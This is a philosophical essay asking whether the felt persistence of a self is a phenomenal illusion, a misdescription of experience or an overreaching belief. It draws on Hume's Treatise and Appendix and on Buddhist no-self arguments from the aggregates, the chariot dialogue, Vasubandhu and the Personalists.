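# Whether the sense of a persisting self is an illusion or a misdescription of experience

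## What is claimed when the lasting self is called an illusion

Most people assume that they have been the same self since childhood and will remain that self until they die. David Hume in the eighteenth century, Derek Parfit in the twentieth and Buddhist philosophers for more than two thousand years have denied that any such separate, lasting thing exists. Writers who agree with them often add that the self is an illusion, which is a stronger claim. An illusion, in the ordinary sense, involves how things appear, and people could wrongly believe in a lasting self without ever seeming to experience one.

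A woman of fifty remembers her tenth birthday. She pictures the cake and candles from about table height, feels a little of the old excitement, and thinks, "That was me." The picture, its low angle and the excitement are things she feels. She also believes some things about the memory, such as that the party really happened and that she is the same person as the girl at the table. It is hard to say whether she feels the "me" or believes it. She may find a lasting self in the memory, as she finds the candles, or the memory may contain only candles and excitement, and she adds the self.

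Nobody in this dispute has to deny that a girl and the woman she grows into are the same human being. The dispute is about the *self*, the supposed single thing that has a person's experiences and stays the same through them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Personal Identity* avoids the word "self" because it sometimes just means "person" and often means an unchanging, immaterial subject of consciousness. Struhl (2020), in *What Kind of an Illusion Is the Illusion of Self*, lists nine features of the self that Buddhists reject, among them that it is permanent, that it owns the body and the experiences, and that it controls what the person does. Struhl keeps the word "person" for the sum of the bodily and mental processes, which nobody rejects. Balog, in *The Illusion of the Enduring Self*, prefers to say that selves exist as complexes of connected experiences, and that only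 the simple, enduring kind does not exist. This is a version of reductionism about persons, the view that a person's existence over time consists only in physical and psychological facts that one can describe without assuming a separate self. Struhl and Balog differ on this point mostly over how to use the word "self".

### Sameness, lasting and what an experience presents

"The same" can mean exactly alike, as two birthday candles from one box are, or it can mean one and the same thing. Only the second sense, *numerical identity*, matters here, and it holds however much the thing has changed. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) poses the question of personal identity with a pair like ours, a fifty-year-old and a ten-year-old who differ in most respects but whom we might still judge to be one person. Someone who says "I'm not the same person I was in that photograph" is usually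 talking about likeness. The textbook chapter *What Makes You You* points out the slip, since a person can have been one way then and another way now only if it is one person both times.

A thing can also last in more than one way. *Persistence and Change* quotes the philosopher David Lewis's 1986 definitions. Something *perdures* if it persists by having different temporal parts at different times, with no one part wholly present at more than one time. It *endures* if it is itself wholly present at more than one time. Most philosophers on either side accept that the birthday party perdures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Temporal Parts* (2004). The party has an earlier part with games and a later part with cake, and when the candles go out only a bit of it is going on. The girl seems different, since one would not ordinarily say that only a bit of her is at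 the table. *How to Endure* (Hofweber and Velleman 2011) brings out this intuition by supposing that people perdure too. What exists of you right now would then be to the whole of you roughly what the tip of your nose is to your body, yet one "certainly feels more complete than a nose or a navel".

So "that was me" is a weaker thought than it may appear. A concert is numerically the same before and after the interval, and it perdures. If people perdure too, the woman's thought can be true of her as a person even though nothing was wholly present both at the party and forty years later. An experience might likewise present sameness without presenting endurance. The claim that experience presents an *enduring* self is stronger and needs more evidence.

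The ambitious claim may not make sense. Hofweber and Velleman argue that whatever exists throughout an hour has an earlier and a later half, just as whatever stretches along a yard has a left and a right half. The idea of a thing that lasts but has no temporal parts would then be contradictory, though they concede that they cannot force this conclusion on someone who finds the idea coherent. In *So It Goes*, Velleman answers that experience could still present an enduring self, because the idea need not be coherent if that self is only an illusion. This seems right, since a drawing can present a staircase that climbs forever in a closed loop, even though no such staircase could exist.

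The phenomenal content of an experience is what the experience itself *presents* as being so, before any judgement about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Contents of Perception* contrasts the contents of a bucket, which are whatever is inside it, with the contents of a newspaper, which are what its stories convey. Phenomenal content is of the second kind. On the most common account, one states it by giving the conditions under which the experience would be accurate. If a red fish looks blue to you, your experience would be accurate only if the fish were blue, so it is inaccurate whatever you believe about the fish.

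Lasting is a harder case than colour. *Is Endurantism the Folk Friendly View of Persistence?*, a survey study of how people who are not philosophers think about persistence, describes what it would take for experience to present something as lasting. Suppose you watch a dog called Annie run across a park. If your experience presents her as enduring, she looks to you like one dog all the way across, with all of her there at each point. She does not look incomplete, as a bitten biscuit does. The study separates this claim about experience from the claim that people *believe* that things endure, since either could be true without the other. Applying the claim about experience to yourself takes a further step. You see the dog from outside, and it is far from obvious that you in any comparable way see, or remember, the self that is doing the seeing.

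### Flow, ownership and story

Three features of ordinary life can lead people to say that their experience presents a lasting self, and writers on the subject easily confuse the three.

*Felt continuity* is the experienced flow of one moment of consciousness into the next. The girl at the party hears each note of the singing carry over into the next, and she sees the flames waver and go out as one continuous event. This flow lasts seconds. No such flow spans the roughly forty years, with their many nights of sleep, between the party and the memory of it.

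*Mineness* is the supposed feeling that an experience is one's own. Whether there is any such feeling is part of the dispute. Struhl holds that we immediately experience our thoughts, feelings and intentions as ours, and that we remember a past event as something that happened *to me*.

*Narrative unity* is the unity a life has when someone understands its events as parts of one story. For example, a girl's birthday might be understood as her last in the old house and as part of the year she began to write. Struhl describes people building such stories from memories, with a fair amount of unconscious invention, and remarks that the stories seem meaningless without a central character.

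### Where the error could lie

Suppose that Hume, Parfit and the Buddhists are right and there is no lasting self. If the woman meant such a self by "me", her thought was mistaken. The error could be in the experience, in her report of it, or in what she concluded from it.

A *phenomenal illusion* is an experience that presents things as they are not, and it may continue to do so after the error is known. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer figure, which has two lines of equal length. One ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that open outwards, and the finned line looks longer. Someone who measures the lines will stop believing that they differ, but the finned one will still look longer. The false content belongs to the experience, and the belief was only a by-product. A plain false belief can be corrected without leaving a false appearance behind. If a woman has always thought that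 her party was on a Saturday, and an old calendar shows that it was on a Sunday, she changes her mind and it no longer seems to her to have been a Saturday.

Reports of an experience can also be wrong, even when the experience does not misrepresent anything. Balog borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, of a child who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever she opens the door. Balog uses it against the idea that we are aware of our own experiences all the time, but it also fits the birthday example. If someone asks the woman whether she felt like the same self while she was remembering, she turns her attention to the question, thinks "me", finds a "me" there, and reports that it had been in the memory all along. This is *misdescription* in the strict sense, a false belief or statement about what an experience presents, when the experience itself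 does not misrepresent.

Or she may report her experience correctly and then conclude too much. She did picture candles from a child's height and feel excited again, but she infers from this that some single thing has lasted from that table to this armchair. The entry on perception gives an example of being misled in this way. A car in the driveway can mislead you into thinking that your neighbour is home, even though a car can't be accurate or inaccurate. An overreaching belief is easy to confuse with a misreport, and in practice the two probably reinforce each other, since someone who is sure that there is a lasting self will find it natural to say that they feel it.

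The car example shows that some definitions of the illusion are too broad. In *Born Believers?*, a reply to Struhl, Siderits (2021) says that calling the self a phenomenal illusion means *at least* that people's experience commonly includes something they readily mistake for evidence of a self. Taken alone, that condition doesn't require the experience to present anything false. A memory with a low camera angle might meet it just by prompting a false conclusion, as the car does. The comparison with the Müller-Lyer lines holds only if the experience itself presents a lasting self.

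Some philosophers would object that no experience presents anything false. On their view, experience just puts us in contact with our surroundings, or is raw sensation, and error arises only in what we take it to show. They must say the same about the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one of two equal lines looks longer. The question about the self then becomes whether taking oneself to be a lasting self is as automatic, and as unaffected by what one knows, as taking one line to be longer.

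The stubbornness of the sense of a lasting self also does not by itself show whether the error is in experience or in belief. Struhl separates phenomenal illusions from cognitive illusions, which are beliefs so interwoven with the rest of our thinking that they tend to come back even after we have accepted an argument against them. He also discusses Freud's use of the word, on which an illusion is a belief sustained by a wish and may even be true. Struhl thinks the self is an illusion in all of these senses. But if a belief can be this stubborn by itself, the fact that people still feel like lasting selves after reading Hume is weak evidence about what their experience presents.

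### Two questions

Positions on the lasting self differ over whether experience presents such a self and whether one exists. The debate about the passage of time has the same structure. Some philosophers hold that time seems to pass but does not, and others that it does not even seem to pass. *Does it really seem to us as though time passes?* separates what our experience presents from whether it is accurate. It adds that the answers affect which mechanism one should look for, because a mind that tracks something real presumably works rather differently from one that generates an illusion.

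| | There is a lasting self | There is no lasting self |
|---|---|---|
| Experience presents one | Experience acquaints us with a real subject (Nida-Rümelin) | The self is a phenomenal illusion (Struhl, Velleman) |
| Experience does not present one | The self is real, but we know of it only by inference | We misdescribe experience or conclude too much from it (Siderits, Balog) |

The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin holds that we are each aware of ourselves at every conscious moment, and that reflecting on this awareness supports belief in a simple, lasting subject. A defender of the self could instead concede that nobody has ever experienced it and argue, as Struhl describes the move, that we must assume a real self to explain why the stream of experience is unified.

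To call the lasting self an illusion, then, is to claim both that experience presents such a self and that none exists. These claims need separate support. Arguments that no self exists do not show that one seems to exist. Nor would an experience of a self show that there is one, just as lines that look unequal may still be equal. People who call the lasting self a misdescription claim that experience does not present one. They could still believe that a lasting self exists, if they thought that others were right to believe in it but wrong about how they came to that belief.

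Titles are a poor guide to these writers' positions. Balog uses "illusion" in her title, but she thinks that introspection does not reveal the self as simple and that the idea of a simple self is a "conceptual overlay" on experience. Siderits is on the same side, and says explicitly that the self is not a phenomenal illusion.

The answer need not be the same for flow, ownership and story. The experience of singing may accurately present one moment as running into the next. If it presents nothing more, someone who says she felt one self enduring from the first note to the last has misdescribed a flow. With ownership, the first question is whether there is a feeling of mineness at all. If there isn't, the report of one is false. If there is, the feeling might still be accurate. The excitement did belong to that girl, and a feeling that marks it as hers need not present an owner beyond the human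 being who was excited. People compose and understand life stories, and it is hard to see how a story could be false in the way the look of a line is false. If the woman thinks that the girl at the table was already the writer she became, that is a belief, and it may be wrong. The border is blurred, though, because Struhl regards much of our memory for past episodes as already a product of storytelling. One could consistently hold that ownership involves an illusion, flow a misdescription and story only some false beliefs.

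### What could correct the error

If the woman has only drawn too strong a conclusion, a good argument ought to help. If she has misreported her memory, she needs to attend to it more carefully, and perhaps to practise describing it without the words "I" and "me". If the memory itself misrepresents, argument can change her belief without changing how things seem to her. She would then have to learn to discount the appearance, as people do with the two lines, or find some training that changes the experience. Struhl expects to need special meditative techniques even to recognise the illusion, and Velleman also doubts that argument alone could free anyone of the belief.

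The remedy for an error is only a rough guide to what kind of error it was. Siderits points to a distinction in the Abhidharma, a body of systematic Buddhist philosophy, between failings that understanding can remove and failings that need meditative practice. Explicit theories of a self are of the first kind. Many of the second kind are emotional, such as anger, resentment and jealousy, and these reactions sustain the sense of "I" even in someone who has given up the theory. The practice Siderits has in mind builds up contrary habits, such as taking pleasure in another person's good luck. On his account, this changes how people respond to the world but not how it appears to them. So if years of meditation loosen someone's conviction of being a lasting self, the error was not necessarily in their experience, since the meditation may have removed a bad habit rather than a false appearance.

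Nida-Rümelin argues that when we meet an old friend after many years, we perceive the friend as identical with the younger person we knew, and that if no simple self existed, most of what we value in life would rest on an illusion. Balog replies that memory and the other connections within a life give us enough reason to care about ourselves and one another. If Balog is right about where the error lies, the woman could stop believing in a simple self and still remember her tenth birthday exactly as before, including the low angle and the excitement.

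## Hume on mistaking a smooth succession for one lasting thing

Anyone who thinks that belief in a lasting self is an error has to explain why almost everybody makes it. In *Of personal identity*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume traces the error to an ordinary habit of thought. We pass easily along a series of connected experiences, and we mistake that ease for a sign of one unchanging thing.

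### Looking inward

Hume argues against philosophers who hold that we are conscious of our self at every moment and feel it continuing to exist. He says their own experience contradicts them, and asks which *impression* the idea of this self comes from. An impression is a sensation or emotion as one first has it, and Hume holds that every genuine idea copies one. Their supposed self stays the same for a whole life, so he reasons that the impression behind the idea would have to stay the same for just as long. But pains, pleasures, griefs and joys follow one another and never all exist together. Since no impression lasts a lifetime, he concludes that we have no idea of such a self.

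This argument seems hasty. You can get the idea of an ancient mountain by looking at one for a minute, and it isn't obvious why a glimpse of a lasting self couldn't also give you the idea of one.

His report of what he finds when he looks inward doesn't depend on that step. "I always stumble on some particular perception or other," he writes, such as heat, cold, love or pain. *Perception* is his general word for whatever is in the mind, ideas as well as impressions. He never catches himself without a perception, and never observes anything else. He also thinks that each perception could exist alone, with nothing to support it, so it doesn't need a self. In the *Appendix* he added to the *Treatise* in 1740, Hume suggests imagining a mind simpler than an oyster's, with thirst as its only perception. You conceive of the thirst but not of a self, and he sees no reason why adding more perceptions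 should supply one.

Hume allows, probably with some irony, that some metaphysicians might look inward and find something simple and continuous, but he says the rest of mankind are "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions". His own introspection is thin support for so general a claim. He also moves from what experience presents to what exists, on the grounds that we cannot even form an idea of anything beyond perceptions. Cottrell (2015), in *Minds, Composition, and Hume's Skepticism in the Appendix*, notes that Hume qualifies the claim in his anonymous summary of his own book, where he calls the mind a system of perceptions only "as far as we can conceive it".

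"Bundle" may suggest a looser collection than Hume had in mind. Swain, in *Personal Identity and the Skeptical System of Philosophy*, prefers to call Hume's view a causal theory, because Hume says that the true idea of the mind is of perceptions that produce, change and destroy one another. He compares the mind to a republic, which can replace its members and even its laws and still be the same republic.

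### How the mistake happens

If we have no impression of a lasting self, the belief in one must come from somewhere else. Hume's explanation begins with the idea of identity, which he analyses earlier in the same book, in *Of scepticism with regard to the senses*. He argues that looking at a single object gives us only the idea of one thing, and looking at several gives us the idea of number. To think that an object is the same *as itself*, we have to consider it at two times and follow it from the first to the second without finding any change or break. Cottrell compares such an object to a still photograph with a reel of film running beside it.

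Hume's "perfect" identity is a demanding notion because it excludes all change. Something could endure, wholly present at each moment, and still grow or change colour.

Hume thinks that we constantly confuse a succession of different but related things with its opposite, a single thing that lasts unchanged. The mind has nothing new to do from one moment to the next when we follow an unchanging object through time. When we run through a series of closely related objects, each one leads to the next so easily that we hardly notice the change. Because the two activities are "almost the same to the feeling", we mistake one for the other and treat the series as one unchanging thing.

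Hume admits in a footnote that this reasoning is hard to follow, partly because it involves two resemblances. His example is the furniture in his room. When he shuts his eyes and opens them again, his new perceptions exactly resemble the old ones. This first resemblance lets his thought pass effortlessly from old to new, and that effortless passage resembles the state of gazing steadily at one thing. The second resemblance, between two acts of the mind, leads him to take many perceptions for one.

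Hume thinks we can recognize the mistake by reflecting, but he doubts that we can avoid it for long. We are left with two conflicting opinions, that the series is one thing and that it keeps changing. He says in the earlier section that such conflicts make people uneasy, so they look for relief. They are reluctant to give up the sameness, so they invent something that stays the same. In the case of the mind they invent a soul, self or substance "to disguise the variation", which makes the belief in a soul a second error that covers up the first. With plants they may imagine only something mysterious that connects the parts, or just feel inclined to call the plant the same without finding anything to justify it.

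### From a lump of matter to an oak

Hume supports this account with cases that don't involve selves. If a tiny part is added to a mass of matter or taken away, he thinks the result is strictly a different mass, but people call it the same because their thought moves so easily from one to the other. The size of the part matters only in proportion to the whole. A planet that gains or loses a mountain is still the same planet to us, while a change of a few inches would be enough to destroy the identity of some bodies. Hume takes this as evidence that our judgments of identity follow the ease of our own thinking, since a proportionally small change interrupts our thought less.

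We can miss even a large change if it happens gradually, because the mind doesn't feel a break at any particular moment. Once we notice the total change, we hesitate to call the thing the same, unless something else makes it easy to see it as continuous. We still call a ship the same after many repairs because its parts share a purpose. The parts of an oak share a purpose and also act on one another, so we call it the same oak as the young plant even though none of its original matter or shape remains. A river's water can be completely replaced within a day, but we still call it the same river because we expect rivers to flow, and an expected change makes less impression. Hume then argues that the identity we ascribe to a mind must have the same origin.

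Collier (2021), in *Natural belief in persistent selves*, treats the first four cases as experiments and points out that Hume gives no data for them. Psychologists have since collected some. Geoffrey Hall showed people sequences of photographs in which an unfamiliar object lost its parts and gained new ones. They were more likely to judge that the object had survived if the replacement was gradual, even when none of the original parts remained. David Rose described objects that changed suddenly, and told half of his participants that the object had kept its function. Those participants were more likely to judge it to be the same object. These results support Hume about when people call a changed thing the same. But people can call a thing the same without believing that it hasn't changed, and they make the error Hume describes only if they believe it hasn't.

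### Resemblance, causation and memory

In Hume's psychology, three relations lead thought from one idea to another: resemblance, causation and contiguity, which is nearness in space or time. He drops contiguity when he comes to the self. In *Of personal identity*, a paragraph-by-paragraph guide to Hume's section, Mattey explains that nearness in space is irrelevant to successive perceptions and nearness in time would join only adjacent ones.

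Memory creates resemblance among perceptions because a memory is an image of an earlier perception. When the woman of fifty pictures the candles at her tenth birthday, she adds to the series a perception resembling one from forty years before. The more such copies the series contains, the more easily thought passes along it, and the more the whole will "seem like the continuance of one object". Memory therefore helps to produce the identity she ascribes to herself.

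We learn from memory that our perceptions cause one another, and we can then extend this chain of causes to days we have forgotten. Hume asks who can say what they thought and did on the first of January 1715 or the third of August 1733. Nobody concludes from forgetting a day that they were someone else then. So memory can't be all that makes us ascribe identity to ourselves, and in this respect Hume says that memory discovers personal identity more than it produces it.

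Hume's smooth transition happens when someone *thinks back* over a series, so it is different from felt continuity, which spans only seconds. Someone's thoughts can move from the present to a party forty years ago in an instant. If Hume is right, a whole life could strike someone as one continuous thing even though no experience in it lasted more than a short while.

### A real feeling, wrongly taken

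Hume doesn't draw the modern distinction between a false appearance and a misreading of a true one, but most of what he writes fits the misreading. He asks whether, in calling a person identical over time, "we observe some real bond among his perceptions, or only feel one" among our ideas of them. He answers that we only feel one. On his view, thought does pass easily from idea to idea when we survey a life, and our mistake is to attribute that smoothness to the life itself. A reader makes a similar mistake by concluding that a translation is faithful to the original because it is easy to read.

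Hume has a more general reason for placing the error in what we make of our perceptions. While discussing whether the senses could present our own impressions as external objects, he asserts that the perceptions we are conscious of must "appear in every particular what they are, and be what they appear". If that is true, a fleeting perception can't appear to be a lasting one, and nobody could suffer a phenomenal illusion about their own perceptions. The principle is open to doubt, but it commits Hume to placing the error there. When he speaks of "a gross illusion" in the same section, he means the *supposition* that perceptions which resemble each other are numerically the same.

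Some of Hume's wording suggests that the error is in the experience itself. He writes that the series *seems* like one object, and that we make the mistake before we are aware of it. Collier calls the result an illusion, in the sense that the mind interprets experience incorrectly, and compares it to ventriloquism, where the audience believes it perceives something that it doesn't. The comparison doesn't help Collier's case much, because the voice sounds as if it comes from the dummy even to people who know the trick. Hume's "seem" is easier to read as a strong inclination to judge. He says that we attribute identity to perceptions because of how our ideas of them join up "when we reflect upon them", which puts the error after the experiences. In Struhl's terms, this would be a cognitive illusion rather than a phenomenal one.

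Hume also makes two remarks about the dispute that look inconsistent, but an exception he adds to the second reconciles them. Before giving his cases, he says that the controversy over identity "is not merely a dispute of words". At the end he says that subtle questions about personal identity can never be decided, and that we should regard them "rather as grammatical than as philosophical difficulties". He then adds that such disputes are only about words unless the way the parts are related leads people to invent "some fiction or imaginary principle of union". He made the first remark because people do invent something of this kind.

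So the two passages are consistent. The ease of transition fades by degrees and gives us no standard for a cut-off, so it is a question about words whether a ship stopped being the same ship at the fiftieth new plank or the sixtieth. But more than words is at issue when we ask whether some part of the woman has stayed unchanged since she was ten, and Hume thinks that people who say yes have made something up.

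### Is there any mistake to explain?

The philosopher Terence Penelhum argued in 1955 that Hume was explaining an error nobody makes, an objection Stone (1981) quotes at length in *Hume on Identity*. According to Penelhum, a succession of different things can also be one thing, as six different notes can be one melody, and Hume wrongly assumes it can't. Penelhum also rejects Hume's assumption that a thing must stay unchanged to stay the same, because part of knowing what "house" or "person" means is knowing which changes a house or a person can survive. A thing can change and still be numerically the same, so someone who thinks "that was me" may be right.

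Collier replies that Hume is describing what ordinary people believe, not setting a standard of sameness. On Hume's view, they believe that something in them stays perfectly unchanged through life. If they do, pointing out that a looser standard is available doesn't help. The reply makes Hume's case depend on a fact about popular belief, which researchers have tried to test with modern surveys. Cottrell mentions Donald Ainslie's opposing view that Hume is explaining a belief that only philosophers form, when they reflect on their perceptions. Hume's text supports Collier here, since Hume finds the confusion "in our common way of thinking".

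Hume's text gives Collier less support on the standard of identity. Hume says in his own voice, not as a description of what ordinary people think, that the smallest addition to a mass "absolutely destroys the identity of the whole, strictly speaking". He also says everyone must admit that plants and animals change totally within a few years. So people who call the oak the same oak can't all be supposing that it has stayed as it was, unless they believe some hidden part of it has.

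Stone defends Hume differently. He grants that a melody is one thing and that our language lets us call a changed person the same. But a melody never exists as a whole at any one moment, whereas we think a house or a person does. If we only ever find one collection of parts followed by another, nothing has lasted in the way we suppose houses and people last. Hume's argument then becomes an argument against *enduring*, and Penelhum's melody shows only that a person could perdure. Stone concedes that the argument may prove too much. If every change divides a thing into stages, so does getting a minute older, and even Hume's perfectly unchanging object becomes a succession.

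Penelhum's objection seems right if the woman means only that the girl's experiences and her own belong to one connected series. Hume then has nothing to correct except perhaps her choice of words. Swain thinks that Hume accepts an "imperfect" identity of this sort, and that when he calls the identity of minds "fictitious" he is contrasting it with perfect identity, not with real identity. The objection seems wrong if the woman believes that something in her has lasted intact through the forty years, which is the only case where Hume's charge of error applies.

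### The Appendix

By the end of 1740 Hume was unhappy with his own section. He writes in the Appendix that rereading it left him in a "labyrinth", knowing neither how to correct his opinions nor how to make them consistent. He names two principles he can't give up: that all our distinct perceptions are distinct existences, and that the mind never perceives a real connection among distinct existences. He says the difficulty would disappear if perceptions belonged to something simple, or if we could perceive a real connection among them. But he has no satisfactory account of what unites our successive perceptions in thought or consciousness.

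The two principles don't contradict each other, so the trouble must come from something Hume leaves unsaid. Siakel (2018), in *Hume's Appendix Problem and Associative Connections in the Treatise and Enquiry*, counts more than thirty incompatible interpretations. Many disagree about whether Hume had come to doubt his account of what makes perceptions into one mind, or his account of why we believe that our minds are simple and lasting. Only a failure of the second account would directly threaten the smooth-transition story.

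Cottrell thinks the problem lies in the bundle view itself. Hume promises "arguments on both sides", and Cottrell reconstructs the side that seems to be missing. Perceptions make up a whole only if something connects them. We perceive no real connection among them, and Hume doesn't allow perceptions to have hidden relations, so there isn't one. The mind must therefore supply the connection, and it needs a further perception to do that. This works for some of a mind's perceptions, but not for all of them together, because no further perception is left to connect them. They therefore don't make up a whole, and the mind isn't a bundle. Even if this is right, people could still mistake easy transitions for sameness. But that explanation describes a mind running through its own past perceptions, and Hume would still need to explain what makes them its own. Pears (1993), in *Hume on Personal Identity*,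 suspects a related problem, that a perception seems to belong necessarily to the series in which it occurs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each could exist alone.

Donald Baxter's reading, as Cottrell reports it, bears more directly on where the error lies. Baxter finds three claims in Hume that can't all be true: the mind has no identity over time, each of us is conscious of it as having identity, and consciousness never deceives. If the lasting self were a false appearance within consciousness, Hume couldn't resolve the contradiction. He could resolve it by denying the second claim and saying that we are conscious only of perceptions and easy transitions, to which the imagination adds identity. The original section can be read that way, though Hume doesn't propose this solution in the Appendix.

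Swain doubts that Hume had found any new flaw in his theory. On this reading, Hume had mistakenly hoped that an account of the mind would avoid the contradictions he had found in accounts of matter. He came to see that nobody can say what holds *any* composite thing together, and that a theory of the self is no worse off than a theory of causation or of tables. This reading explains the two principles well, but it is hard to reconcile with Hume's calling his account "very defective" and saying that all his hopes vanish.

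Hume was still interested in the problem in 1746, when he wrote to Lord Kames about it. Kames held that he could directly perceive the principle that connects all the thoughts and actions of his life. Siakel points out that Hume called Kames's method more satisfactory than anything that had ever occurred to Hume himself. This is surprising, because Hume had looked inward and found only perceptions. Siakel's explanation is that Hume was giving up the demand for a real connection. By the *Enquiry* of 1748, he thought it enough that we feel our perceptions to be connected. That feeling would justify believing in one connected mind, though still not in an unchanging self.

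## Buddhist arguments that there is no self, and what kind of error they diagnose

In early Buddhist discourses, the Buddha and his monks examine everything they can find in a person and, much like Hume, find no lasting self. Struhl describes their aim as freedom from suffering, which Buddhists trace to craving and attachment, and these in turn to belief in a self. Buddhists therefore had to ask what changes in people who accept that they have no self, and their answers are evidence of what kind of error they took belief in a self to be.

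### The five aggregates

Buddhist texts divide a person into five *aggregates*, which are kinds of bodily and mental process:

- Form is matter, especially the body and its sense organs.
- Feeling is the pleasant, unpleasant or neutral quality of a sensation.
- Perception is recognizing things and sorting them into kinds, as when the girl at her birthday party sees candles *as* candles.
- Volitional formations are intentions, emotions, wishes and other thoughts.
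- Consciousness is awareness of physical or mental objects.

In Ñanamoli's translation of the *Anatta-lakkhana Sutta*, a discourse (*sutta*) to five monks, the Buddha gives two arguments that none of the aggregates is a self. The first is about control. If the body were self, it wouldn't lead to affliction, and people could choose what it was like just by saying so. They can't, and he says the same of the other four aggregates.

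This argument sets a high standard for what counts as a self. The woman who remembers her tenth birthday can raise her hand or turn her thoughts to the party, but she can't decide not to age. The argument counts against a self with full command of body and mind, but not against one that only watches what happens.

The Buddha then asks whether the body is permanent. The monks say that it is impermanent, and agree that what is impermanent is painful. He asks whether anyone should regard such a thing as "mine", as "I" or as "my self". They say no, and he repeats the questions for the other aggregates. Struhl's version is shorter: a self would have to be permanent, and neither any one aggregate nor all of them together is permanent. It omits the step about pain, and that step makes the original partly advice about what not to identify with. The shorter version is also open to Penelhum's objection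 to Hume, that a thing can change and still be numerically the same. To answer it, Buddhists need to show that the aggregates perish and new ones replace them, and later Buddhist philosophers did argue that each lasts only a moment.

Neither argument rules out a self *outside* the aggregates. Brahmanical philosophers, who opposed the Buddhists in India, believed in such a self, a permanent observer and controller of body and mind. To rule it out, Buddhists need the further premise that a person is nothing more than the five aggregates, which Struhl calls the exhaustiveness claim. In Thanissaro's translation of the *Samanupassana Sutta*, the Buddha says that whoever assumes a self is assuming all five aggregates or one of them. This is a claim about what people have in mind, and it could be true even if there were a self that nobody had thought of, so it is better suited to diagnosing an error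 than to proving that no self exists.

Vasubandhu, a Buddhist philosopher of the fourth or fifth century, tries to close the gap by asking for evidence of a self. *The Soul Theory of the Buddhists*, Stcherbatsky's 1919 translation of an appendix to Vasubandhu's main treatise, begins with his argument that we could know of a self only by perceiving or inferring it. We infer the power of sight, for instance, because a blind person and a sighted one can attend to the same object, but only the sighted one sees it. Vasubandhu finds nothing comparable that only a self could explain. Struhl makes a similar appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of not assuming more things than an explanation needs, but admits that it doesn't prove there is no self. The case therefore depends on how well the aggregates explain what people use a self to explain.

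### The chariot

In the dialogue *Milindapañha*, the monk Nāgasena tells King Milinda that his own name is only a "designation in common use" and refers to no permanent individual. Milinda objects that in that case nobody wears the monks' robes or meditates, and anyone who killed Nāgasena would commit no murder. Oklahoma State University's *What is a Chariot?* reprints the exchange.

The king then asks whether Nāgasena is his hair, teeth, liver or any other part of his body, and whether he is any one of the aggregates, all of them combined, or something outside them. Nāgasena says no every time, and Milinda accuses him of lying. Nāgasena asks how the king got there, and the king says he came by chariot. Nāgasena asks whether the chariot is the pole, the axle, the wheels, all of the parts together, or something besides them, and the king says no each time. But the king insists that he told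 the truth, because people use the word "chariot" on account of those parts. Nāgasena congratulates him and says that his own name works in the same way.

Denying that all the parts together are the chariot may seem odd, but perhaps the point is that the same parts in a heap would not be one. The dialogue shows that a name can be useful, and sentences containing it true, even if it doesn't name an extra ingredient. It doesn't show that people are like chariots in this respect, and a believer in selves will say that people do have an extra ingredient.

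Nobody seems to have an illusion about chariots. If Milinda had believed that his chariot contained a permanent essence besides its wheels and axle, he would have misunderstood the word "chariot", but the chariot would have looked the same to him as to everyone else. To the extent that the comparison holds, it supports treating the error about the self as a false belief rather than a false appearance.

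Vasubandhu turned the idea of a convenient designation into a theory, which Das explains in *Vasubandhu on the First Person* (2023). A thing exists only *conventionally* if we lose it by breaking it up or by removing its qualities in thought. A pot is gone once you smash it, and nothing is left to call water once you take away in thought its look, its liquidity and its other qualities. Vasubandhu thinks only momentary items such as heat, colour and pain pass both tests, and these exist *fundamentally*. But he says that people who assert that the pot exists are still telling the truth, a conventional truth. As Das explains it, such statements are useful because they indirectly track how the fundamental items are.

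In this sense, "person" is a convenient designation for a causally connected stream of aggregates. The woman's thought "that was me" can therefore be conventionally true. Vasubandhu says the mistake is to take the aggregates, which are real, for an agent or subject that controls them. Struhl attributes part of this mistake to language, since a single noun encourages us to look for a single thing, and Siderits gives the word "I" a similar role.

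### The Buddhists who believed in persons

The Vātsīputrīyas, Buddhists often called Personalists, thought this left out something real. They held that there is a person who is neither the same as the aggregates nor different from them. Vasubandhu's appendix is mostly a debate with a Personalist.

The Personalists' best argument starts from premises that all Buddhists accepted. The Buddha said that he had been the teacher Sunetra in a previous life. Sunetra's aggregates had perished long before, so "I" can't have referred to them. It can't have referred to an eternal soul either, because the Buddha denied that there is one. Yet he said something true about someone. The Personalists conclude that a person depends on the aggregates without being identical to them, and can therefore continue when the aggregates are replaced.

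They compare the relation to that between fire and fuel. There is no fire without fuel. They argue that if fire were altogether different from fuel, burning fuel wouldn't be hot, and that if the two were identical, what burns would be the same as what is burned.

Vasubandhu asks what his opponents mean by "fire". If they mean flames that arise from wood as curds arise from milk, then the wood comes first, and the two are different things. If "fire" means only the heat in a burning log and "fuel" means the log's other elements, the two are still different. If both words mean the whole burning log, the two are the same. He finds no sense in which fire and fuel are neither the same nor different.

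This argument shows that fire is a bad example, but it refutes the Personalists' general position only if everything real is either a basic element or a collection of basic elements, which they deny. Vasubandhu has a better argument about how we know persons. The Personalists say that we become aware of a person by seeing a human shape, though the person is neither the shape nor something apart from it. Vasubandhu replies that we become aware of milk in the same way, through its colour, smell, taste and feel. The Personalists did not dispute the earlier claim that milk is only a name for a combination, so they need a reason to treat persons differently, and they never give a convincing one.

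The Personalists also had support from a sermon in which the Buddha calls the aggregates a burden and the person its carrier, since a burden can't carry itself. Vasubandhu answers that earlier aggregates weigh on later ones, which makes the later ones the carrier, but this sounds forced. His better reply is that the sermon describes the carrier as a venerable man with a certain name, family and diet, which are the details we use to identify a person in the ordinary sense.

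Vasubandhu explains why the Buddha didn't simply tell people that there is no self by recalling the wanderer Vatsagotra, who asked the Buddha whether there is a self and got no answer. The Buddha explained afterwards that if he had said no, Vatsagotra might have thought that he used to have a self and had now lost it. Apparently, someone can accept that there is no self and still think of himself as one.

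### Memory without an owner

Memory is the hardest case for a theory that replaces a lasting owner of experiences with a series of causes. If a girl's experiences ended forty years ago and nothing has lasted since, it is unclear how the woman she became can remember them.

Vasubandhu lists the conditions for her to remember the party. Her attention must turn towards it, and something similar to it or connected with it must come to mind, perhaps because someone has just blown out a candle. She mustn't be in pain, grieving or distracted. Her present state must also descend from the girl's original experience through a chain of moments, each of which helped to produce the next. Without that descent, even the most suitable state of mind isn't a memory. But descent alone isn't enough, since most of what we have experienced isn't on our minds.

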